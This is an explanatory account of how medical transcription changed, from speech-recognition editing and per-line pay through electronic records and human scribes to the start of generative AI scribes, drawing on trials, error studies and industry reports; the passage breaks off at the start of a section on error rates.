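David hoped that editing would let older transcriptionists keep working, since his respondents were older than the general population and typing wears out the wrists. But he also noted that editing is hard for people with poor eyesight, that some older workers were reluctant to learn the new systems, and that the pay was often lower.

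### A randomised test

The best experiment on editing software drafts found it slower than ordinary typing. In *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid*, Mohr, Turner and colleagues (2003) took dictation from doctors in endocrinology and psychiatry and randomly assigned it to be either typed as usual or drafted by software and corrected by a person. They also randomly assigned the secretaries and transcriptionists to the two methods. They measured productivity by the staff time spent per minute of dictation.

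The endocrinology secretaries were 87.3% as productive editing drafts as typing (confidence interval 83.3% to 92.3%), so work that took an hour to type took about 69 minutes to edit. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014) gives lower figures for psychiatry from the same experiment, which covered 2,354 reports. Psychiatry transcriptionists were 63.3% as productive with drafts and psychiatry secretaries 55.8%. At 55.8%, an hour of typing became about an hour and three quarters of editing. The doctor, the secretary and the type of note all made a significant difference to productivity.

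This was the only randomised trial among the 14 studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed. Their table reports it correctly, but their introduction cites it as evidence that speech recognition improved productivity, the opposite of what it found. Most of the other studies measured something other than productivity, such as accuracy or turnaround time. At one of three military medical facilities, for example, radiology reports came back in 4.7 hours instead of 15.7. That doesn't show that the reports took less labour, because turnaround can also fall when reports spend less time in a queue. Zhou and colleagues add that contracts usually fix turnaround, so it can differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the software.

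### The gains that managers reported

Later reports from hospitals and clinics were much more favourable. Carol Weishar of Advanced Healthcare, a group of 14 clinics in Wisconsin that began to switch in 2004, told Chavis that productivity had risen by 35–40%. Collins reported a 25% rise at her hospital in Orlando. Software sellers quoted gains of 25–50%. Jordan Hospital produced 14,000 more lines a month within two months of starting.

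Mercy Health Center cut its transcription costs from an estimated 18 cents a line to 11–12 cents in two years, although its own example for one pay period, $36,699 for 289,929 lines, works out to 12.7 cents. Poudre Valley Health Systems in Colorado cut overtime pay by 85.7%, which saved $300,000 a year.

None of these is a controlled comparison, and several things probably explain the gap between them and the 2003 trial. The staff in Mohr's trial had six hours of training, according to Johnson and colleagues, while Weishar's first groups needed three to four months of practice before the clinics saw a benefit. The software was probably also a factor. Kivi, who entered the business around 2000, thinks typists who said then that they could work faster without it were probably right. A hospital that was free to choose could also keep its worst dictators on full typing, which raises the average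 gain on the rest.

Reported editing speeds also depend on what companies count. According to Kivi, the large vendors' systems measured an editor's speed only while she was working inside a document, leaving out the time she spent opening the job, downloading the recording and closing the file. He puts true output at about 80% of the reported figure. If a manager compared this figure with typing speeds measured over a whole shift, an apparent 25% gain would mean output had not increased.

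The managers' figures also include the effects of changes other than the software. Mercy replaced its whole dictation system at the same time. Poudre Valley advertised a fall in turnaround for discharge summaries from 30 days to under two, but the first seven days of that reduction came before it installed the software in February 2006. The managers had also chosen the systems they were praising, and the articles were about successful installations.

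Weishar's estimate deserves more weight than the others because it includes the disappointing result that her fastest typists gained only 10–15%. The rest of the clinics' gain came from slow and average typists. This pattern is expected if listening time limits the saving. A gain of 25–40% for an average editor by about 2007 is therefore plausible, but doubling is plausible only for a slow typist with a clear dictator. Yet one industry figure told For The Record (2007) that speech recognition would double productivity, so the same volume would need half as many transcriptionists.

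At first the reduction mostly affected people outside the permanent staff. Jordan Hospital stopped using contractors and paying overtime. Mercy, which had spent $20,000 to $60,000 a month on outside companies, spent nothing on them after September 2006, and Poudre Valley brought outsourced work back in-house. For these hospitals the software reversed some of the previous decade's outsourcing. Much of the lost work had been done by self-employed typists or transcription companies elsewhere, so the loss would not appear in the hospitals' own headcounts. Don Fallati of Dictaphone, a dictation company, told Chavis that a hospital with less work than staff could move people to other tasks or count the smaller payroll as part of the return on its investment.

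### What the editors caught

Zhou and colleagues measured how much human correction improved the software's drafts. They used 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two hospital groups, in Boston and Colorado, which used the same back-end software. For each note, a pharmacy or medical student supervised by two physicians made a separate transcript, replaying the recording at different speeds and checking doubtful passages against the patient's record. The researchers then compared this transcript with the software's draft, the transcriptionist's corrected version and the version the doctor signed.

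The error rate is the number of errors per 100 words of the reference transcript. An error is clinically significant if it could plausibly change how somebody reads the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through a billing mistake or a lawsuit. Two physicians judged each error independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
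|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist's correction | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The 97–99% accuracy claimed in 1997 would mean one to three errors per 100 words, but the error rate for ordinary hospital dictation was still well above that 19 years later. Drafts of discharge summaries had the most errors, at 8.9 per 100 words, and drafts of operative notes had the fewest, at 6.1. About a third of the errors were missing words. Some of the others changed the meaning. In one draft "the patient disagreed" became "the patient did agree", and in another "Rapamune", a drug that prevents organ rejection, became "Verapamil", a drug for blood pressure.

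Transcriptionists removed about 94% of all errors but only about 91% of the clinically significant ones. The difference is small, and it makes sense because "Cereal high resolution anoscopy" is obviously wrong, while a sentence with the wrong number or a missing qualifier still reads smoothly. In one note the software dropped "PRN" ("as needed") from a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, so the patient appeared to need a dose every four hours regardless of pain. Both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed the omission.

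The doctors' review halved the share of notes with a significant error, but it was far from thorough. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained a transcriptionist's mark for a word she could not make out, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

The study covers only one company's software at two organisations. When the researchers tested their checkers on 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher. The study also counts only departures from what the doctor said, which leaves out any mistakes the doctor dictated. It includes no reports typed from scratch, so it shows how much editors improved a draft but not whether edited reports were as good as typed ones.

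In a study published in 2014, Gary David and colleagues had 79 expert transcriptionists log the errors in 2,391 dictations over one working day. Roop (2015), in *The Human Touch*, reports that for hospital inpatients, the study found 153 critical and 403 major errors in reports made with speech recognition, compared with 20 critical and 82 major errors in typed ones. The most common critical errors were wrong patient names, wrong drug names and wrong doses.

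Those counts are better evidence that somebody needs to check dictation than that typing is safer than editing, because Roop does not give the number of reports in each group. If 85% of the reports had started as drafts, Kivi's estimate for the national companies, there would have been almost six drafts for every typed report. The reports that started as drafts had about eight times as many critical errors as the typed ones and about five times as many major errors, so the two methods could have had similar error rates.

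### Eight cents typed, four cents edited

Transcriptionists on production pay are paid by the line, so if an edited line pays half as much as a typed one, they must finish twice as many lines an hour to earn the same. Employers justified the lower rate by saying that editing was quicker, and David found that this belief lay behind the lower base rate. One transcriptionist wrote to For The Record that she got 10 cents for a typed line and 4 for an edited one, and that when she asked why, she was told she made fewer keystrokes. Devrick says that vendors "touted (but not necessarily proven)" the productivity gains that were supposed to make up the difference.

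The table sets out some documented rates, with the output an editor would need to match her pay for typing at the same employer.

| Case | Typed line | Edited line | Output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon typist, 2012 (Eramo) | 9 cents | 5 cents | 1.8 times |
| Letter-writer (For The Record) | 10 cents | 4 cents | 2.5 times |
| Industry average, 2018 (Kivi) | 8 cents | 4 cents | 2 times |
| One large vendor after a pay cut, 2018 (Kivi) | 7 cents | 3 cents | 2.3 times |

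An editor quoted on the website of Dolbey, a software vendor, said the pay rate for edited work was usually 50–60% of the rate for typed work, so an editor would have to produce 1.7 to 2 times as much to earn the same amount. The reported output gains of 25–40% fall well short of even the lower figure.

Kivi calculates that a typist producing 150 lines an hour at 8 cents a line earned $12 an hour, about the same as the median wage in 1999 before adjusting for inflation. An editor who finished 200 to 240 lines an hour at 4 cents earned $8 to $9.60. After the rate fell to 3 cents, the editor earned $6 to $7.20, less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Employers have to make up the difference because, as AHDI's *Understanding Pay Models and External Factors Affecting Pay Methodologies* (2015) explains, the minimum wage applies regardless of how much an employee produces. Kivi worked for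 a company that sold all-American transcription in competition with these vendors, so he had reason to present them badly, but his figure for typing speed is close to the 146 lines an hour implied by the 1999 wage and rate.

His figures also favor the editor in one respect, because they assume 50-line reports. Clinic reports averaged 35 lines and radiology reports 10, and opening and closing a file takes as long for a short report as for a long one.

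An editor who produced 40% more lines per hour with the software spent 29% less time on each line, but halving the rate cut her pay per line by 50%. Her employer could have cut an 8-cent rate to 5.7 cents without lowering her hourly pay, or to 6.4 cents if her gain was 25%. Any lower rate moved money from the editor to her employer, the software vendor or the hospital.

Some employers avoided this. Collins's hospital in Orlando paid by the hour, plus the same incentive for an edited line as for a typed one. Advanced Healthcare expected its staff to slow down while they learned, so for two months it paid each of them her average past bonus. Weishar explained that transcriptionists were hard to find and "You don't want them to get mad and leave."

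That reasoning became weaker as transcription jobs grew scarce. In the same period, many hospitals moved from hourly pay to pay by the line or closed their transcription departments and outsourced the work. Electronic records reduced the amount that doctors dictated, and an Indian company would type and check a line for 4–5 cents. Yaniszewski could barely hire anyone in 2008, but by 2018, according to Kivi, a single vacancy drew hundreds of well-qualified applicants within a day. Employers could then cut the rate per line by more than the software had reduced the work. A third of David's respondents were the only earner in their household, and many of the most experienced felt they could do no other job, which made it harder to refuse the lower rates.

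Other parts of the job went unpaid. Software filled in the patient's name, birth date and record number, and some vendors told hospitals not to pay for those lines, though the transcriptionist still had to check them. In May 2012, thirteen transcriptionists sued Transcend Services, a large transcription company, alleging that it paid them only for time with their hands on the keyboard and that their pay fell below the minimum wage as a result.

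Kivi also says that some vendors began to charge transcriptionists a penalty for sending a doubtful report to a quality checker. He says that only companies with large offshore workforces did this, though that is a competitor's claim. The penalty gives an editor who can't make out a dose a financial reason to guess instead of leaving the blank or flag that was supposed to alert the doctor.

### The vendors merge

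Speech software companies and transcription companies needed each other, because the software depended on a steady supply of corrected reports and the transcription companies employed the people who corrected them. By 2007 Dictaphone was a division of Nuance, a speech software company in Massachusetts. In 2008 Nuance bought eScription, whose software Poudre Valley used. The hospitals in Zhou's study were using eScription under Nuance's name in 2016. Nuance also bought Transcend in the same year that its transcriptionists sued.

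MedQuist took the opposite route, from typing to software. It and CBay bought the bankrupt Spheris in 2010. In 2011 MedQuist bought M*Modal, a smaller developer of speech recognition, and took its name. A private equity firm bought the combined company in 2012, largely with borrowed money. As the price per line fell and doctors dictated less, M*Modal filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It came out of bankruptcy later that year with much less debt.

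The technology and the workforce later separated again. 3M bought M*Modal's technology in 2019, and the staff who edited and scribed went to a separate company, AQuity Solutions. Nuance sold its transcription services in 2021, a year before Microsoft bought the rest of the company. In 2023 IKS Health, the firm that hired Indian doctors as scribes, bought AQuity, including what remained of MedQuist's transcription workforce.

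## Electronic records, self-typing doctors and human scribes

A hospital that used back-end speech recognition still had to pay someone to correct the drafts. The electronic health record (EHR) gave it a way to stop paying, because doctors now had to open the record to read results and order tests, and the hospital could ask them to write their notes there too.

American doctors adopted EHRs quickly because the government paid them to under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law. *An old-school fix to doctors' tech woes* (Zillman, 2015) reports that doctors who switched could receive tens of thousands of dollars, and that by 2015 the government was cutting the fees of those who had not. By 2017 about 86% of American physicians used an EHR, according to a review by Miller and Flieger (2020). *Medical Scribes*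 (Gellert, 2023) gives figures of 75% for doctors in office practice and 92% for hospitals.

### How the typing moved to the doctor

HITECH still allowed doctors to dictate and transcriptionists to send the finished reports into the EHR. But EHRs were expensive, and hospitals looked for savings to offset the cost. Clay (2019), in *Transcription Trends*, cites a hospital group in Buffalo, New York, that was spending more than $100 million on an EHR. She writes that after such a purchase, managers ask doctors to write their own notes, move their transcriptionists to other jobs or hand the work to an outside company, and demand a lower price per line. Clay ran transcription operations at one of those companies, so she saw the bargaining first-hand but had an interest in complaining about it.

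Doctors had two tools for writing notes without a transcriptionist. The first was the template, which offered ready-made text, drop-down lists and check boxes. The doctor now inserted the stored paragraph of normal findings that a typist used to add, and had to make sure it was true of the patient.

The second was front-end speech recognition. *Analysis of Documentation Speed Using Web-Based Medical Speech Recognition Technology* explains that it lets the doctor finish the note as soon as she has entered it. The hospital pays no line charge and has no turnaround time to enforce. Some products let the doctor choose, such as one 3M advertised in which she could either "self-edit" the text or send it to a transcriptionist.

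The share of American healthcare providers using speech recognition rose from 22% in 2009 to 47% in June 2013, according to Speech Technology's *M\*Modal Files for Chapter 11*, which does not separate front-end from back-end use. The later change is clearer at the hospital groups in Boston and Colorado that supplied the 217 dictated notes from 2016. Front-end speech recognition had become the main type at both, according to Zhou's *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the final report on a project that ran from 2015 to 2019. So the two organisations with the best evidence of what transcriptionists caught had largely stopped sending them the work within about three years.

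### More time at the computer

A study of 471 primary care physicians, cited by Miller and Flieger, found that the physicians spent 3.17 hours a day on the EHR and patients' online messages and 3.08 hours on office visits. A 2016 study cited by Fortune found that doctors spent 37% of each visit at the computer and about two more hours on the EHR after work.

These figures include ordering tests and answering messages, and neither has a baseline, so they can't show how much of the time came from losing the transcriptionist. Zillman cites a study in which practices with four or more clinicians became more productive with EHRs and smaller ones became less productive. Its authors thought larger practices did better because their doctors could use the records to communicate with one another.

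Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of speech recognition, but most leave out longer notes such as discharge summaries. *Risks and benefits of speech recognition for clinical documentation* (Hodgson and Coiera, 2015) identified 23 studies, most of them comparing speech recognition with dictation and typing in radiology. The studies varied a great deal, and radiology reports are short and highly structured, so they are a poor guide to discharge summaries.

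Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, tested doctors working directly in an EHR. Thirty-five emergency doctors from four Sydney hospitals each did a simple and a complex task twice, once with keyboard and mouse and once with speech recognition. The complex task included checking a blood glucose level, adding a diagnosis, placing an order and writing a discharge note. It took 192 seconds on average with the keyboard and 224 with speech, 17% longer. The simple task took the same time either way.

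Not counting typing slips such as missing full stops, the doctors made 26 errors with the keyboard and 137 with speech, or about 0.4 and 2 errors per task. The researchers judged that 43 of the speech errors and 9 of the keyboard errors could have caused major harm to a patient.

This was the researchers' second experiment. After the first, in 2015, they listed 33 problems, updated the software and repaired the connection between the speech program and the EHR. Typing slips then fell sharply, but the more serious errors with speech fell only from 138 to 137.

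The result is solid within the experiment's limits, but the doctors also used voice commands to move around the record, and the researchers traced 98 of the 137 errors at least partly to the software or its connection to the EHR. A doctor who clicks into a box and dictates a paragraph would probably make fewer errors. The experiment compared speech with the doctor's own typing, with no transcriptionist in either case, so it doesn't measure what doctors lost when they stopped working with transcriptionists.

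### Errors that a spellchecker cannot see

A typist's error often produces a nonexistent word, which a spellchecker marks, but speech software can only write words in its dictionary, so its errors are correctly spelled. In one of Zhou's examples, the software wrote "There is no facial Miami" instead of "hypomimia", a loss of facial expression, and a reader who knows medicine will at least notice the error. In the other, it wrote "She is on lasix" instead of "lithium", which looks correct unless the reader remembers that the patient has bipolar disorder and that Lasix is a drug for fluid retention.

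The doctor who dictated a note knows what she meant, which should make her a better checker than a transcriptionist, but she has little time to proofread. Clay cites a study of dictation errors which concluded that doctors do not always edit their dictation and may miss mistakes when they do. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* found that doctors missed errors even in notes that a transcriptionist had already corrected.

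Zhou's team tried to build software to do some of the checking. They trained statistical models on 137,247 office notes and tested them on 598 sentences, about half of which contained an error. The best model scored 81% on a measure that combines the share of faulty sentences it caught with the share of its warnings that were right. If the two shares were equal, it would have missed about one faulty sentence in five, and about one warning in five would have been false.

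### Sixty corrections a shift

The most detailed study of doctors correcting their own dictation comes from Denmark, where hospitals made the same change without HITECH. The University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors' workload* (2026) reports on research by Silja Vase, who followed doctors, medical secretaries and IT staff at a hospital that had used speech recognition for over a decade. The doctors stopped to fix transcription errors more than 40 times a shift, or about 602 times a month.

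The counts come from a small sample. Vase (2025), in *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, shadowed three doctors in 2022 and collected 220 of their notes from 20 shifts. All three had been training the software to their voices for more than five years.

| Doctor (pseudonym) | Shifts | Words | Corrections | Corrections per shift | Corrections per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
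| John | 6 | 5,326 | 286 | 48 | 5.4 |
| Kasper | 8 | 8,625 | 497 | 62 | 5.8 |
| Peter | 6 | 5,663 | 425 | 71 | 7.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from Vase's totals. The average was 60, so "more than 40" is cautious. The monthly figure assumes ten shifts. Overall, the doctors made 6.2 corrections per 100 words. The true error rate was presumably higher, because Vase counted only the errors they fixed. The rate in the American drafts was not much higher, at 7.4 errors per 100 words, but the languages and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

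The supplier reported over 95% accuracy for the department. Its software started each doctor at 100% and subtracted for every correction, so doctors who hardly used it or left mistakes in scored close to 100%. One secretary told Vase that a physician with a score of 97% might simply not correct much.

The doctors' corrections were also supposed to train the software, as American transcriptionists' corrections had done. The doctors marked each wrong word, and the secretaries checked the marked words and forwarded them to the supplier. Because of a technical fault, a whole department's corrections had no effect on the software for a year, and nobody noticed. Vase calls such effort "faux data work". The doctors could not see their own accuracy scores, so they could not tell whether their marking helped.

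Secretaries used to book X-rays and other tests while they typed the doctor's notes. When doctors took over the typing, they also took over the booking, though some began printing out the record and marking it with a code so that a secretary could make the booking. A hospital that counts only the typing it has saved will overlook the booking work that moved to doctors.

Vase did not time the corrections, so the university's headline claim that doctors spend "hours" on them rests on her observation and interviews. Sixty corrections a shift would take ten minutes at ten seconds each, or half an hour at 30 seconds each. Marking words for the supplier makes the longer time plausible on some days.

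### Ten minutes at two wages

The cost of ten minutes of a transcriptionist's or doctor's time can be worked out from hourly rates. In 2018 a transcriptionist typing at the standard minimum speed earned about $12 an hour, or $15 with a quarter added for pension, leave and insurance. *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors' productivity and patient throughput* (Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues, 2019) uses two hourly costs for senior Australian emergency doctors, in US dollars.

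| Who makes the corrections | Cost per hour | Cost of ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionist | $15 | $2.50 |
| Doctor, lower estimate | $129.81 | $21.64 |
| Doctor, higher estimate | $165 | $27.50 |

A doctor's minute costs nine to eleven times as much as a transcriptionist's. The difference for a whole note is smaller, because a transcriptionist has to listen to the entire recording and the doctor does not.

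A fairer test compares the cost of the doctor's extra time with the price of transcription. At 10 to 12 cents a line, a hospital paid $4.70 to $5.64 for a 47-line discharge summary. At the lower estimate, a doctor's time costs $2.16 a minute, so the hospital loses money if she spends more than about two and a half extra minutes on the note. The average software draft of that length had 38 errors, which would leave her about four seconds to correct each one. At ten seconds each, the corrections would take more than six minutes and cost about $13.70.

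The doctor would have spent some time reading the transcriptionist's version anyway, and the note is ready at once instead of hours later. An American family doctor may also cost less than an Australian emergency specialist, but even at half the rate, the corrections would cost more than the transcription.

Hospitals made the change anyway, probably because they did not pay for most of those minutes. Transcription companies billed for their work, but a salaried doctor who finished her notes in the evening cost her employer money only if she saw fewer patients, claimed overtime or resigned. Independent doctors with admitting rights absorbed all the extra time themselves. Susan Fesmire, a Dallas internist, told Fortune that she used to have 20 charts to finish at the end of every day, which was "like constantly having homework that you don't finish".

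### Hiring someone to type again

Doctors responded by hiring people to write for them. Medical scribes had taken notes for emergency doctors since the 1970s, according to Fortune, but they became common outside emergency departments only after 2009. A scribe follows the doctor from patient to patient, often with a computer on a wheeled stand, and writes the note while the doctor talks and examines. The doctor then checks and signs it.

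Kevin Hopkins, a family doctor in Ohio who called himself a "poor typist", was seeing 18 to 25 patients a day and struggling with the EHR, so he handed data entry to a medical assistant. Zillman reports that Hopkins's productivity rose by 40%, though this is one doctor's account of his own clinic.

The scribe's job is wider than the transcriptionist's was. In Walker and colleagues' Australian trial, scribes also looked up old results, followed up with porters and specialists, booked beds and printed referral letters. The job is narrower in one respect, because the scribe hears the conversation as it happens and can ask the doctor about a doubtful word.

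### How many scribes

The non-profit Kaiser Health News reported in Fortune that the number of American scribes grew from 15,000 in 2015 to an estimated 100,000 in 2020. Nobody counted the scribes, and the main estimates all come from the scribe industry or have no named source.

| Published | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 10,000 at work | The chief executive of ScribeAmerica, the largest scribe company |
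| October 2014 | 20,000 by the end of 2014 and 100,000 by 2020 | The scribes' trade body and the industry |
| September 2020 | 15,000 in 2015 and 100,000 in 2020 | Not stated |
| January 2023 | "As many as 100,000" | "Current estimates" |

The American College of Medical Scribe Specialists, the industry's trade body, also certified scribes. In *The Rise of the Medical Scribe Industry*, Gellert, Ramirez and Webster (2014) note that the College's leading financial sponsor was ScribeAmerica, and that the College's executive director said it "protects the medical scribe industry". They call all the growth estimates anecdotal because no federal or state agency monitored the industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not track scribes separately.

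The forecast from 2014 and the estimate for 2020 are the same round number. People seem to have repeated the forecast until it was mistaken for a count, though this is unproven. The estimate also came out in a year when, as Fortune itself reported, many scribes had lost their jobs because of the pandemic, at least temporarily.

The companies' own headcounts allow a rough check. ScribeAmerica was said to have more than 5,000 scribes in 2014, a quarter to a half of the 10,000 to 20,000 then claimed nationwide. In 2020 its parent company put the number at 26,000 in the United States. If its share had not changed, the national total would have been between 52,000 and 104,000. So 100,000 is possible but near the top of the range, and the number of scribes grew substantially on any of these figures.

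A headcount also overstates the amount of labour. Scribes at one company, eScribe, worked 20 hours a week on average. If that was typical, 100,000 scribes did the work of 50,000 full-time employees. But some practices trained their own medical assistants to write notes, and the companies' figures would leave them out.

### A job for the year before medical school

Transcriptionists often stayed in the job for decades, while most scribes meant to leave within a year or two. Sam Jones of eScribe told Zillman that the company mainly hired people who were finishing college or taking a year out before training as doctors, nurses or physician assistants. He said pay across the industry ranged from $8 to $20 an hour. In 2020 an American scribe earned about $2,500 a month, according to Fortune.

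Scribes' training was short, and no law required it. eScribe trained them for 80 to 100 hours, ScribeAmerica gave them a two-week orientation followed by supervised work, and another company, PhysAssist, trained them for five days. The trade body's certificate required 200 hours of clinical work, and candidates needed only a high school education. In Australia, Walker and colleagues' trainees did 30 to 40 hours of reading and online study and two days in a classroom, then worked beside a doctor for 3 to 16 shifts until they were competent. This training cost $5,015 per scribe.

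These costs recur because scribes keep leaving. In *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters*, Danak, Guetterman and colleagues (2019) report that scribes on a gap year typically leave after 9 to 12 months, and that nearly every physician they interviewed raised turnover as a problem. A doctor who had got used to one scribe had to start again with another, much as a transcriptionist had to develop an "ear" for each new doctor.

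Low pay is part of the reason, and it is hard to raise. *The future of medical scribes documenting in the electronic health record* reports on a conference where one expert said that the model was "built on unlivable wages". Another said that higher pay might keep scribes for ten years, but the doctor would then have to see more patients to cover it. *Inspired Spine Smart Universal Resource Identifier (SURI)*, a paper presenting a rival software product, estimates that a scribe costs $47,000 to $50,000 a year and that a doctor recovers this by seeing at least 1.3 more new patients a day.

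That condition is awkward because scribes are meant to relieve tired doctors. In one study that Miller and Flieger summarise, 18 primary care doctors worked with and without a scribe in alternating three-month periods. Seventeen said they were more satisfied with their jobs when they had a scribe, but only 11 said they would take on more patients in return for a full-time one.

### What the trials found

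Walker and colleagues ran the largest of the randomised trials described here, in five emergency departments in Victoria, Australia, between 2015 and 2018. They gave 88 doctors a scribe on randomly chosen shifts and compared 589 shifts with a scribe to about 3,300 without.

Doctors saw 1.31 patients an hour with a scribe and 1.13 without, a gain of 15.9%. Patients' median stay fell from 192 minutes to 173, while the wait to see a doctor did not change. The gain was largest for senior doctors assessing patients on arrival. Scribes made no measurable difference in the areas for minor cases.

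In the trial, a scribe cost $20.51 an hour, plus about $5 an hour for training spread over 1,000 hours of work, for a total of $25.51. The extra patients were worth $24.75 per hour of the doctor's time, slightly less than the scribe cost. The net saving of $26.15 an hour therefore depended on shorter stays, which the researchers valued at $26.91 an hour in the running costs of a treatment cubicle. A hospital that could not fill the cubicle or cut its staffing would not have made that saving.

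The doctors were volunteers who knew what the trial was testing, and they chose their own patients, which may have biased the results in the scribes' favour. In the scribe group, 29% of patients were admitted to hospital, against 32% in the group without scribes, so the scribe group's cases may have been slightly easier. However, most of the doctors were new to working with a scribe, which may have reduced the benefit. Nobody recorded unpaid overtime, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with scribes went home earlier.

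For nine months, Friedson randomly assigned scribes to about half the shifts of some doctors in three emergency departments near Denver (*Medical Scribes as a Health Care Input*, 2018). Doctors with scribes used less overtime, and the benefit was greater at the busiest times of day. Patients waited about 13 minutes less when doctors had scribes, according to Medical Xpress (2017). A scribe company later owned by ScribeAmerica paid for the trial, but the university ran it independently, according to Health Data Management's *Medical scribes help reduce patient wait times in ERs*.

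Friedson also found that doctors with scribes recorded more treatment per visit, measured in the units that determine payment. They may have done more for each patient or only written down more of what they did. Some studies found that scribes paid for themselves by raising income. In one family practice, two scribes cost $79,500 a year and brought in the equivalent of $168,000. Miller and Flieger point out that some of the gain in such studies comes from billing visits at a higher level, which benefits the practice but raises costs for whoever pays the bill.

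The evidence is weaker outside emergency departments. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* describes a two-year randomised pilot in 18 specialty clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs. It found "suggestive evidence" of higher productivity in cardiology and orthopaedics. The gain appeared in visits per full-time doctor but not in patients per day, and patients were no more satisfied than before.

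Together, the emergency department trials suggest that a scribe lets a doctor see roughly one extra patient every five or six hours. An earlier analysis that pooled four non-randomised studies found a similar gain of 0.17 patients an hour, with a range from 0.02 to 0.32. All of these studies compared doctors who had scribes with doctors who typed or dictated into an EHR. Because none compared scribes with transcriptionists, they cannot show whether hospitals would have done better to keep using transcriptionists.

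### A scribe in Mysore

Typing work moved to India again, this time to be done during the appointment. Fortune describes a podiatrist near Seattle who wears a small camera on his glasses. His scribe, Jacqueline, watches from Mysore, 8,000 miles away, and writes up the visit in the patient's record. Her employer, Augmedix, had 1,000 scribes in South Asia and the United States in 2020. It hired people with a bachelor's degree or the equivalent and trained them for about three months, longer than most American scribes were trained.

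Doctors paid $12 to $25 an hour for scribes. Physicians Angels, the company that supplied Fesmire's scribe for $14 an hour, started its scribes in India at $500 to $600 a month and paid senior ones $1,000 to $1,500. If the company billed full-time hours at $14, it took in about $2,400 a month for each scribe and paid a beginner between a fifth and a quarter of that. A decade earlier, Indian typists had received a smaller share of the hospital's price per line, partly because more companies stood between them and the hospital.

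The old difficulties returned in milder form. Fesmire thought the notes by her scribe, who goes by "Edwin", were more accurate and complete than her own, but he once had to ask her what chicory was after a visit from a Louisiana patient. According to a consultant, some scribe companies had lax data security. Federal law generally let doctors share what was said in a visit with a scribe company without asking the patient, but about a quarter of states required everyone's consent to a recording. At a Massachusetts doctors' group that always asked, 1% of patients refused.

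Remote work was still a small part of the business in 2020. ScribeAmerica said its remote scribing had tripled since the start of the pandemic, but a large majority of its American scribes still worked in person.

### Did scribes let the software off the hook?

Gellert and his co-authors, who worked on information systems for a Texas hospital group, argued in 2014 that scribes would make the EHR worse in the long run. They reasoned that EHR companies improve their products when unhappy doctors and hospitals press them to, and that a doctor with a scribe stops complaining because she no longer struggles with the software. Under less pressure, the companies would keep selling the same product, which is cheaper than redesigning it.

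They also worried about orders. When a doctor enters a prescription herself, the EHR can warn her about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, but scribes aren't trained to judge such warnings. The body that accredits American hospitals therefore barred scribes from entering orders. Gellert and his co-authors expected busy doctors to let them do it anyway. In the Australian trial, a scribe once ordered an X-ray for the wrong patient and then caught the mistake.

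In The Hospitalist's *A workaround*, Christine Sinsky of the American Medical Association rejects the word "workaround" and calls scribing "a logical and strategic delegation of work according to ability". She argues that it lets society get more from the money it spends on training doctors. Jones of eScribe, which sold scribing services, told Zillman that even the best software would not read a doctor's mind, so somebody would always have to write down what happened.

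The two sides disagree about how much of the work the software causes. If a better-designed EHR would make most of the typing unnecessary, using scribes delays that improvement. But if notes take time to write in any system, someone has to write them, and it is expensive to have a doctor do it. The history of transcription supports Sinsky on this point, because doctors were delegating their notes to typists long before they had EHRs.

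Gellert's mechanism also works only if scribes are common enough to quiet the complaints. By his own calculation, even 100,000 scribes would have meant one for every nine physicians, and most physicians without one were still using the software themselves and still complaining. Neither side offered evidence on whether EHR companies responded to the complaints. In 2023 Gellert repeated the argument but called the scribe industry "primarily a symptom" of too little investment in the EHR and its artificial intelligence, which is much closer to his critics' position.

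## Generative AI scribes

Ambient AI scribes now do much of the work of writing up a doctor's visit. They record the doctor and patient talking, then draft the note with a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce more of it. The doctor still has to correct the draft and sign it. In 2015 Sam Jones, whose company supplied human scribes, had argued that somebody would always have to write down what happened in a visit.

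### From conversation to signed note

The doctor gets the patient's consent and starts a recording, usually on a phone. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe used in Stanford's emergency department that drafts four sections of the note from a phone recording.

The software first works out who is speaking. It cuts the audio into short stretches, measures the sound of the voice in each, and groups the stretches that sound alike. Dictation did not need this step because only the doctor spoke. In a visit, "my father had a stroke at 60" is family history if the patient says it, but it may be the patient's own history if the patient's daughter says it.

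Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript, and the language model turns the transcript into a note. The model's instructions set the format, typically the patient's account, the examination, the doctor's assessment and the plan. Different instructions produce different notes from the same visit. *One note in three* (2026), which counted errors in three commercial products, ran one product with two templates and got two notes from each consultation.

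*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a fact can be missing from the draft because the model dropped it or because nobody said it aloud. If a doctor feels a lump but doesn't mention it, the draft will not include it. Doctors who use these products therefore have to say their findings aloud during the examination, which is a partial return to dictation.

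Finally, the doctor reads, edits and signs the draft. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, calls this a new responsibility, because the doctor is legally signing text that a machine helped to write.

Vendors also control these tools and can update them without notice, as Afshar and Baumann (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of their trial at the University of Wisconsin. Their team therefore tested its usage and documentation figures every two weeks for sudden shifts.

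### Why the error rate no longer works

The error rate is a better measure for dictation, where the report should contain roughly what the doctor said, than for ambient notes, which leave out most of the words in the visit and rewrite the rest.

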